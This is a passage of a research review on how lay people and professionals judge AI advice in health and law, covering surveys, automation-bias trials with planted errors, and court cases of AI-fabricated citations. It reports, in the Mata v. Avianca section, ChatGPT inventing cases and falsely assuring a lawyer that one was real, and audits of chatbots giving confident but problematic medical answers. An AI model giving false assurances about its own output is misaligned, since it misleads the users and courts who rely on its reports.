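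Some participants said a consultation should end in a prescription. They felt they could rest without anyone's advice, so a doctor who only recommended rest gave them nothing for their time off work. One said that "action is better than doing nothing", and another suspected a scam when the chatbot said no medicine was needed. Others relied on experience, including a participant whose doctor always gave antibiotics for a fever. Only two of the 100 said they made their choice because antibiotics don't work against viruses.

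Neither chatbot said how sure it was, so the study doesn't directly test expressed uncertainty. But the guideline treatments sometimes left a decision to the patient, such as whether the pain was bad enough for a tablet, and one participant found this less believable because Indian doctors don't usually offer options. Participants also described the other chatbot as smarter, more human or more empathetic, although the conversations were otherwise nearly identical and the researchers varied which chatbot gave which one. Participants seem to have liked the treatment first and then attributed these qualities to the chatbot that recommended it.

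A second group of 100 people saw the guideline treatments with a short explanation. For the cold, the chatbot added that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and that the recommended treatment was preferable. This time 85% preferred the guideline chatbot. The gap between education groups remained, but support for the guidelines rose in both.

The size of this shift is encouraging for designers who worry that sound advice will put people off. However, the explanation included an argument against the rival treatment, while the rival chatbot gave no argument of its own. A chatbot that gave a plausible reason for antibiotics might have persuaded just as many people. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and nothing in the Indian study suggests that its participants would have resisted a bad explanation.

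The participants all came from one campus and judged treatments for fictional patients. People may behave differently with a real illness. In the hospital experiment in Sichuan, patients with access to a chatbot that warned about antibiotics left with fewer prescriptions, although patients there were also used to receiving them.

### Surveys of accuracy and helpfulness

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do and cover chatbots those people have used, but they record opinions rather than behaviour. In October 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,111 adults about health information, and about 22% said they got it from AI chatbots at least sometimes. Pew's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) reports how people rated the sources they used, including those they used only rarely.

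| Source | Extremely or very accurate | Not too or not at all accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65% | 4% |
| Major health websites | 48% | 9% |
| AI chatbots | 18% | 23% |
| Social media | 7% | 47% |

Most of the remaining chatbot users chose "somewhat accurate". Only 18% rated the information highly for accuracy, but 48% rated it highly for convenience and 41% for being easy to understand. Many people therefore use chatbots for health information without thinking they are especially reliable.

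Among the small group who often used chatbots for health, 45% called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used them for health less often. Experience may have persuaded frequent users, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more, and either could happen even if frequent users were wrong about the accuracy.

A later Pew survey, in June 2026, asked about usefulness instead. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults had used one to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful.

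The gap between 47% for helpfulness and 18% for accuracy resembles the gap between satisfaction and accuracy in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because the surveys took place eight months apart and defined users differently. People can also have good reasons to value information they only partly trust. A patient who asks a chatbot about a term in her lab results may get a lot of help from a roughly correct explanation if she then discusses the results with her doctor.

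### Confidence in telling true from false

The health policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and asked how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false. For information from AI chatbots, 56% were very or somewhat confident. Confidence was higher for information from social media (61%), family and friends (77%) and doctors (80%).

More people felt able to judge social media than chatbots, even though Pew's respondents thought social media much less accurate. People can feel able to judge a source without trusting it. Someone who assumes that most health posts are wrong may feel quite capable of dealing with them. Chatbot answers vary in accuracy but are mostly well written, so readers may have fewer clues about which ones to believe.

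Among people who used AI for health information at least monthly, 69% were confident in their ability, compared with 51% of other respondents. The poll didn't test whether they were better at it. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers who thought they knew a subject well judged GPT-3.5's answers about as badly as everyone else. If that also holds for health information, many of the 69% are overconfident.

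Confidence may have grown over time, but the surveys don't establish a trend because they asked different questions. In June 2024, KFF found that 42% of respondents were confident they could tell true from false information from chatbots. The later figure of 56% was for health information, not information in general. The share of adults who consult AI about health at least monthly rose from 17% to 29% in the two years.

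A separate Pew question suggests that many people know they need help judging health information. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, found that half of adults have at least some difficulty judging whether health information from any source is accurate. When two pieces of information conflict, 54% find it hard to know which to trust. An honest expression of uncertainty from a chatbot could help these people if they wanted one and could interpret it.

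### Asking people whether they want to see uncertainty

Pasquini and colleagues also asked what people look for in those who give them health information. Most said it was extremely or very important that such people have medical training (75%), are open about conflicts of interest (73%) and are easy to understand (72%). The list of six qualities didn't include admitting uncertainty. The support for openness about conflicts suggests that people value candour, but this openness concerns a source's motives rather than the limits of its knowledge. People who want clarity might also dislike hedges that make an answer harder to follow.

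*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested ways to show how factual a chatbot's answers are. In interviews, participants agreed that it would help to know how confident the chatbot was. They often thought a label such as "high confidence" was enough for a simple question. One participant wanted a percentage for harder questions and for a question about a drug, saying, "I would feel more safe and trusting if it said the percent."

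That participant wanted the percentage partly for reassurance. People who ask for a confidence score may be imagining a high one, and an answer marked 50% might not reassure them. Another participant took high confidence to mean that the AI had "double-checked" and "verified" its answer. A score that comes from the model's own probabilities involves no such check, so it could give this user more assurance than the evidence supports.

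People also differ in how much they welcome uncertainty. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke (2023), who developed a scale for how much people like to hear about scientific uncertainty and then had participants read science news. On average, disclosing uncertainty made no difference. Readers who scored high on the scale trusted the scientists more when the story disclosed uncertainty. Readers who scored low found the story less credible when an outside scientist raised the doubt.

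These opposite reactions cancelled out in the average. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues saw only a small effect of abstentions on overall ratings until they separated people by their need for closure. Patients are also divided about doctors who admit uncertainty. An average rating can therefore make people seem indifferent to expressed uncertainty when many of them strongly like or dislike it.

### Whether higher stakes make people want candour

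Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* generally agreed that confidence information mattered most for high-stakes subjects, and one gave health and career-related finances as examples. The 2024 KFF poll is consistent with this, since 54% of adults trusted chatbots for practical tasks such as cooking and only 29% for health. But the poll measured trust rather than whether people wanted confidence information, and people may trust chatbots less on health because they think the questions are harder.

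Evidence from behaviour is weaker. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 812 people faced six difficult questions about films. Some had access to AI advice, and some people in each group had money at stake. Those with neither AI advice nor money at stake suspended judgement on about 17% of questions. Access to AI advice almost eliminated this. Having money at stake didn't make people significantly more likely to suspend judgement, though it did make their answers more accurate.

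The advice also raised people's average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when it was. This experiment concerns people's willingness to admit their own ignorance, not whether they want an AI to admit its ignorance. The payment rule also matters, because guessing was the sensible choice if a right answer earned money and a wrong one cost nothing. Small payments for film trivia also don't reproduce the stakes of a question about a drug dose.

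In the Indian study, a more serious case sometimes had the opposite effect. When participants discussed the toddler with diarrhoea, one called a child's illness "an emergency situation", and another wanted to give the child anything that would bring quick relief. Raghunath and colleagues observed that urgency made participants even less open to advice without medicine. A frightened parent may be just as impatient with a chatbot that says it is unsure, though participants weren't choosing between a confident and an uncertain chatbot.

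A simple calculation shows why high stakes can push people either way. In the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, a right answer (with probability $p$) earns 1, a wrong one costs $L$ and an abstention is worth zero. For a real person, the value of an abstention, $v$, depends on what she can do next. She is better off with an abstention when

$$p - (1-p)L < v, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{L + v}{1 + L}$$

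Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so $L = 4$. If an abstention leaves the user no better or worse off ($v = 0$), she should prefer abstention to any answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. A pregnant woman who can easily ring her obstetrician about her aspirin dose might have a $v$ of 0.9, and should then want only an answer at least 98% likely to be right. Someone who can't reach a doctor, and who will get worse without treatment, might have a $v$ of −2. She is better off with any answer with more than a 40% chance of being right.

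When the stakes are higher, a wrong answer can do more harm, but so can having no answer. People with a doctor to call have good reason to want a chatbot to admit uncertainty, while people without one may reasonably prefer a guess. Many chatbot users are in the second group. In a March 2026 KFF poll, 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. The Pew Research Center found that uninsured Americans were more likely than insured ones to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting for age and income.

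A hedge may suit these users better than an abstention, because it gives them the best available answer along with a reason to be careful. None of these studies compared hedging with abstention for people who had other sources of help and people who didn't. An experiment that did so would need to vary the stakes, the chatbot's candour and the availability of other help separately, then record which chatbot people chose to use again.

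## Whether professionals judge AI advice better than lay people

A chatbot that admits doubt often refers the user to a professional, but the professional may be using a language model too. An obstetrician would probably notice if a chatbot wrongly recommended 325 mg of aspirin to a pregnant woman, because she prescribes the drug regularly. She might miss an error about a rare condition she hasn't read about since medical school. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine over one's own evidence. Researchers have looked for it mainly in medicine, by giving doctors and other health workers advice that is sometimes wrong.

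### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A professional can go wrong by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. If all the advice in a trial were wrong, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would get a perfect score. If it were all right, so would a doctor who copied everything. A trial therefore needs both kinds of advice and has to report the results separately:

$$a = \Pr(\text{follow} \mid \text{right advice}), \qquad b = \Pr(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong advice})$$

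Here $b$ is the rate of following wrong advice, and $1 - a$ is the rate of rejecting right advice. The difference $a - b$ is zero for someone who always follows, never follows or decides by tossing a coin. For yes-or-no decisions it converts directly into the AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

A doctor who follows 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice has an AUC of 0.8.

As in other reliance experiments, researchers can ask doctors to decide before seeing the advice, but committing to an answer may make them less willing to change it. Comparing doctors who get the advice with a separate group without AI avoids this problem, but it measures only the average effect of the advice.

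### Doctors who received planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

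Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in graded each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors scored an average of 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

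If these averages cover all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only in the three that contained them, doctors lost about 28 points on those three, even though they were free to ignore the advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. It also had no group without AI, so doctors with the flawed set may still have done better than they would have alone. With only 22 doctors in each group, the trial was too small to show reliably whether experience helped.

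### Whether experience helps

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. The radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
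|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made radiologists better at resisting wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when they received one. As the middle column shows, every group also rated mammograms incorrectly about a fifth of the time despite a correct suggestion, so experience hardly changed how often radiologists rejected good advice.

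*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* had medical students and primary care doctors diagnose ear infections with invented AI advice, and found improvement on both sides. In the table, a value above 1 in the first column of figures means the AI tended to mislead people into a wrong diagnosis. A value above 1 in the second means people tended to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI could have corrected it.

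| Clinical experience | Misled by wrong advice | Kept a wrong diagnosis despite right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Up to 5 years | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6–10 years | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 years or more | 0.9 | 0.68 |

Experienced primary care doctors have seen many ear infections and learned how they turned out. Experience may help less with the rare conditions that doctors are most likely to want advice about.

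Doctors may also be as willing to follow advice from a person as from an AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of taking advice when unsure.

### Right advice that doctors didn't use

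Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. They gave complex cases to 50 doctors, some still in training, from internal, family and emergency medicine. All could use their usual resources, and a randomly chosen group also had GPT-4.

Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, so doctors who had submitted its answers would have done much better.

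Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they didn't test these explanations. A doctor who writes a poor prompt may never see a correct suggestion to accept or reject, much like the lay participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment who left out important symptoms.

The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors with a model's advice outperformed doctors without it overall. But a standard answer raised accuracy by only 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, and neither gain was statistically significant. Doctors can also judge advice more harshly when they know its source. The physicians who graded GPT-3's answers for Shekar and colleagues gave lower scores if they knew an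 AI had written them.

### Doctors and lay people looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. The lay people judged whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma. The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph, listing up to three possibilities. The AI was right about 80% of the time in both experiments. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence score, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

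Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more closely. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with a written explanation and 14.6 with the prediction alone. The doctors' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whatever kind of explanation they saw.

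Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist the AI's errors. Xu explains in an MIT news article (Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*) that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion.

That may be true, but the doctors had much less accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, while lay people were right about 70% of the time on an easier task. A doctor who replaced a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. A better test would count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

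The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the doctors to be labelled "deferential". This comparison is fairer, but the label is a poor measure of deference. It applies to anyone who got no image right when the AI was wrong, and each participant saw only two or three such images. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two such images wrong, and so would usually be labelled deferential. Some of the difference between students and doctors may also reflect how much they knew about skin disease.

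The doctors also left much of the AI's good advice unused. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time. Even if the AI was right in all of those cases, doctors put its diagnosis first on only about four in ten of the images it got right. They included the correct disease anywhere in their list about 60% of the time, so many seem to have treated the AI's answer as one possibility among several. That is a sensible way to guard against errors, but it makes the first diagnosis less accurate when the AI is usually right.

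When the AI's answer came with a written explanation, showing it before doctors had made their own diagnosis raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first, although the order did not significantly affect final accuracy.

### When medical knowledge can't help

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors could correct an AI by watching what happened to patients. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 fictional patients with an invented drug. An AI that was not a language model had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

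Doctors saw each patient's outcome immediately, but they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the doctors failed to notice that too. Lay people made similar mistakes in an earlier study.

Acting on a false label can make it look true. Suppose a doctor treats 25 of the 30 patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" and 15 of the 30 others. On average, 18.5 of the first group and 13.5 of the second will recover, which seems to confirm the labels. The doctor can discover the error only by comparing the treated patients in one group with those in the other, since 70% of them recover in both groups.

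Doctors couldn't use their medical knowledge because the disease was invented, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often they would catch a wrong dose of a familiar drug. It does suggest that clinical training alone doesn't make people good at learning from noisy results, which are often the only feedback doctors get.

### Health workers and the voice of the chatbot

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women support mothers and newborns in their own villages, and most have a high-school education. They had done this work for about 15 years on average, but none had used a chatbot built on a language model.

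Health workers saw screenshots of four chatbots that gave the same health information in different voices. One was neutral, one cited what most local health workers do, one told a story about a colleague, and one spoke on behalf of the health department. Each worker judged four pieces of advice, some right and some wrong, and said whether she would follow each one. Some questions had a clear answer in official guidance, such as when to give a vaccine. Others were less clear in practice, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth.

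| Voice | Followed right advice, clear questions | Followed wrong advice, clear questions | Followed right advice, unclear questions | Followed wrong advice, unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most colleagues do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

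Workers followed the storytelling chatbot's wrong advice every time on unclear questions, though the percentages imply only 16 such decisions. Across both kinds of question, they followed about 34 of 36 wrong answers from this chatbot and only 2 of 25 from the health department version, a difference too large to dismiss as chance.

Workers followed the official voice's correct advice about 90% of the time, so it didn't simply make them more suspicious of everything. Some said its formal tone reminded them of their training and made them slow down and compare. By contrast, one worker was confused when the storytelling chatbot advised against giving a missed measles and rubella vaccine later, but she accepted the advice because another health worker had supposedly given the same advice.

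Because of their different voices, the four versions differed in what the workers could check as well as in tone. A worker who knows the official guidelines can recognise a false statement about them, but she can't as easily reject a story about a colleague who stopped trying to persuade a family, because the story could be true even if the colleague was wrong.

Workers liked the storytelling chatbot best, even though they were least able to catch its errors. It won 53 of its 61 comparisons with other versions, while the health department chatbot won 11.

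### Showing doctors which advice is doubtful

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model to test whether a warning could help doctors spot bad advice. In the trial, 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy score with a coloured traffic light. The score was an average of scores from three language models of different families.

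Doctors with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9), whereas the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested on lay people didn't improve accuracy. Doctors may be better able to act on a warning because they know enough to work out a different answer.

However, the trial tested the two signals together, so the gain may have come from general caution rather than from knowing which cases to examine. The overall result also doesn't separate following flawed advice from rejecting good advice. Because half of the recommendations were flawed, greater caution could have raised scores even if doctors also rejected some good ones.

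Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice deliberately, so the three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. If several models had learned the same outdated treatment, they might all rate it highly and give the doctor a green light.

### Whether professionals check in practice

The case for relying on experts is that they can check an answer, but how much work this takes depends on the kind of advice. Sánchez notes that a radiologist can easily inspect a spot that an AI has marked on an image, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That would help explain why AI has improved cancer screening more clearly than it has improved doctors' reasoning.

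The screening evidence comes from real work under the usual pressures. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice, and had 44% less reading to do. So routine use doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefits of AI. But the AI's marks on an image help by giving readers something to check, so they don't help with cancers the AI fails to mark. In a small experiment, ten British readers working alone caught 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed, but only 39% when they worked with the AI.

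The case against relying on experts is that they may not check AI advice even when they are able to. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality research agency, warns that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists time pressure among the factors that can lead clinicians to accept wrong suggestions. The 2026 trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva adds fatigue on long shifts and the feeling that someone else shares the responsibility.

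These reasons are plausible, but the trials of language models described here didn't vary time pressure, so they can't show how much it matters. The doctors in the 2025 trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still let errors through, which suggests that this can happen without extreme haste.

Checking also finds fewer errors per hour as the AI improves. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes. If half of the answers are wrong, as in the flawed cases that Qazi and colleagues prepared, a doctor finds an error every ten minutes on average. If one answer in 50 is wrong, finding an error takes her more than four hours. Trials with many planted errors therefore exaggerate the total harm that a good system would do, but they may underestimate the chance that any given error gets past a busy doctor who has learned to expect none.

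Long use of AI might weaken the skills professionals need to check its advice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who used AI to find growths in the bowel. Working without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in patients could also explain the fall.

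The medical evidence suggests that experts are somewhat better than lay people at judging AI advice. Their knowledge sometimes lets them reject a wrong answer, especially if they have formed their own view first. But their advantage is smaller when the error lies outside their experience, and they also tend to reject good advice.

### Lawyers and financial professionals

There is less evidence on lawyers and financial professionals, and none of the experiments above included them. The medical results may not apply to them. Ploug and colleagues, cited in Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), found that the qualities that matter for trust in AI differ between healthcare, finance and law.

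Lawyers can often check an answer more directly than doctors can, by looking up the statute or judgment it cites. But some lawyers have filed AI-invented citations in court, so being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee that they will.

A good trial would give lawyers draft memos with both sound and flawed passages. Specialists who didn't know which lawyers had used AI would count the errors the lawyers left in and the sound passages they wrongly removed. A single grade for quality could hide both kinds of mistake, since a clear, well-organised memo might score highly despite one invented precedent.

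In finance, an analyst can check a revenue figure against a company's accounts in minutes. Researchers could plant errors in such figures and measure how often analysts caught them. For personal advice, they could follow Takayanagi and colleagues and have experts judge in advance which investments suit each client. If an adviser then rejected a suitable investment, that would count as a mistake even if its price later fell.

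## Court records, audits and incident reports: errors that passed as sound advice

Law has the fullest public record of AI errors that people acted on, because judges often write down what happened when a lawyer cites a case that an AI invented. For medicine and finance, most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots questions and grade the answers.

A wrong answer usually does harm only if it sounds sure enough that the user doesn't doubt it and the user acts on it without checking.

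### *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, an American injury claim against an airline, two lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing many cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel responded that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

The invented cases looked convincing partly because a legal citation lists the parties, court, year and page number, with no place to express doubt. One of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that the case was real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. A search there would have exposed the error, but he relied on ChatGPT's answer.

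The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. So the penalty was partly for how they behaved after others questioned the cases.

### How many cases courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated content, and did more than mention it in passing. Many entries record a warning rather than a fine.

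Of the 1,492 American entries in the data when Vaquill AI downloaded it in October, people representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put the split at 60% to 40% in June. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), says it is no wonder that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or cheap AI tools.

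These shares don't show which group checks its citations more carefully, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI. Lawyers can usually look cases up, yet they account for hundreds of entries. Their American entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

The number of new cases worldwide now seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

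Part of the fall is probably due to delays in adding cases to the database, which listed 1,522 at the end of May. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, courts had by then issued about 1,700 of the decisions now listed, so Charlotin must have added well over 100 of them later. The counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

Counts for other countries depend on what they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's list that includes suspected cases, reached 100 British cases in October. In Canada, courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, according to Law360 Canada.

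### From the prompt to the penalty

Court decisions rarely record what the user asked the AI, or even which AI they used. Only 117 of the 587 American entries for lawyers name the AI tool.

In an English assault case from 2026, an investigating police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim personal statement (VPS), which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The prompt asked for "the most tear-jerking VPS to make a judge or reader weep", according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge a four-year sentence, but the judges said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The police took the officer off frontline duty.

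The judges objected to how the officer had produced the statement, and the report mentions no invented facts. But a court treats such a statement as evidence of what someone has suffered, and a judge could not have told from the text how much of the emotion came from the prompt.

A web search can also prompt an AI answer. In another 2026 case, a senior Crown Prosecution Service prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understands that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory. Unlike chatbot users, people who see an AI answer above their search results can mistake it for something the search found.

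The size of a fine is a poor measure of how bad a lawyer's original error was, because courts often also consider how the lawyer reacted to being caught. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, an American appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and said that a more forthcoming response would probably have brought a lesser penalty. In June, another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also said that admitting they had used AI and apologising might have reduced the penalty.

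Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits. Even then, the other side and the court have spent time looking for cases that don't exist.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

A real case can be as misleading as an invented one if the lawyer misdescribes it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer used AI to revise a brief and didn't verify the citations. The opposing side complained of fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

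Errors in the corrected brief were harder to detect. Anyone can search a judgment for a quoted sentence and find that it isn't there, but they have to read and understand the judgment to tell that a paraphrase is wrong.

The database reflects this difference. Among the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 42 involved something the AI had fabricated, such as a case, a statute or an exhibit. In 28, someone had misrepresented a real authority, and all but two of these also involved fabrication. Misrepresentation on its own may be rare, or courts may seldom notice it or blame AI for it, since human lawyers also overstate what cases decided.

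An audit of legal research tools suggests that such errors aren't rare. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real legal documents before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library.

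These figures don't show how often a citation failed to support a claim, because they also include answers that were simply wrong. The tools have changed since the audit, but Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in medicine with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

Citations from a professional tool can also make checking seem unnecessary. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the publisher of Westlaw. Vaquill AI quotes the court's warning that errors remain a risk "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

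### How often lawyers made citation errors before AI

In *A Typology of Typos* (2026), Sobel, Liu and Park looked for AI's effect on legal citations in millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. They found no spike in invalid citations. About 6% of citations were defective each year, including the years before chatbots, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

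This is strong evidence that invented cases have not flooded the courts, but it can't rule out a smaller problem. If AI supplied 5% of all citations and invented 2% of those, invented cases would make up 0.1% of all citations, or 1,000 in every million. That would be hard to detect against an ordinary error rate of 6%. The data also end in 2025, before most of the decisions in Charlotin's database.

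Sobel and colleagues argue that AI hallucinations don't differ in form from other citation errors, so courts shouldn't punish them differently. But they point out that an imperfect citation can still work. A reader can often find the right case despite a wrong page number, whereas no search will find a case that doesn't exist. The 6% therefore includes many errors that do less harm than an invented case.

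### Two audits of medical answers

In April 2026, two medical journals published audits of AI that seem to show very high error rates. In *BMJ Open*, Tiller and colleagues tested answers to questions the public might ask. In *JAMA Network Open*, a team from the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested diagnostic reasoning.

| | Tiller and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance | 29 written cases, with questions at each stage |
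| Models | Five chatbots, in versions from 2024 or earlier | 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Main result | 50% of answers problematic, including 20% highly problematic | Lists of possible diagnoses often not fully correct more than 80% of the time |
| Main reason for caution | Questions designed to draw out bad advice | All-or-nothing marking |

Tiller and colleagues called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. Questions that asked for a list or an open-ended reply produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots consistently sounded confident and refused only two of the 250 requests, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

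Users would have had trouble checking the answers. The references scored 40% for completeness on average, and no chatbot gave a fully accurate list.

The researchers acknowledge that their results may overstate how often chatbots give bad advice in ordinary use, because they wrote the questions to push the models towards misinformation and included subjects where it is common. One of the models was also old when they ran the test in February 2025. According to PsyPost, the version of ChatGPT was 3.5, which dates from 2022, while the other four models dated from August to December 2024.

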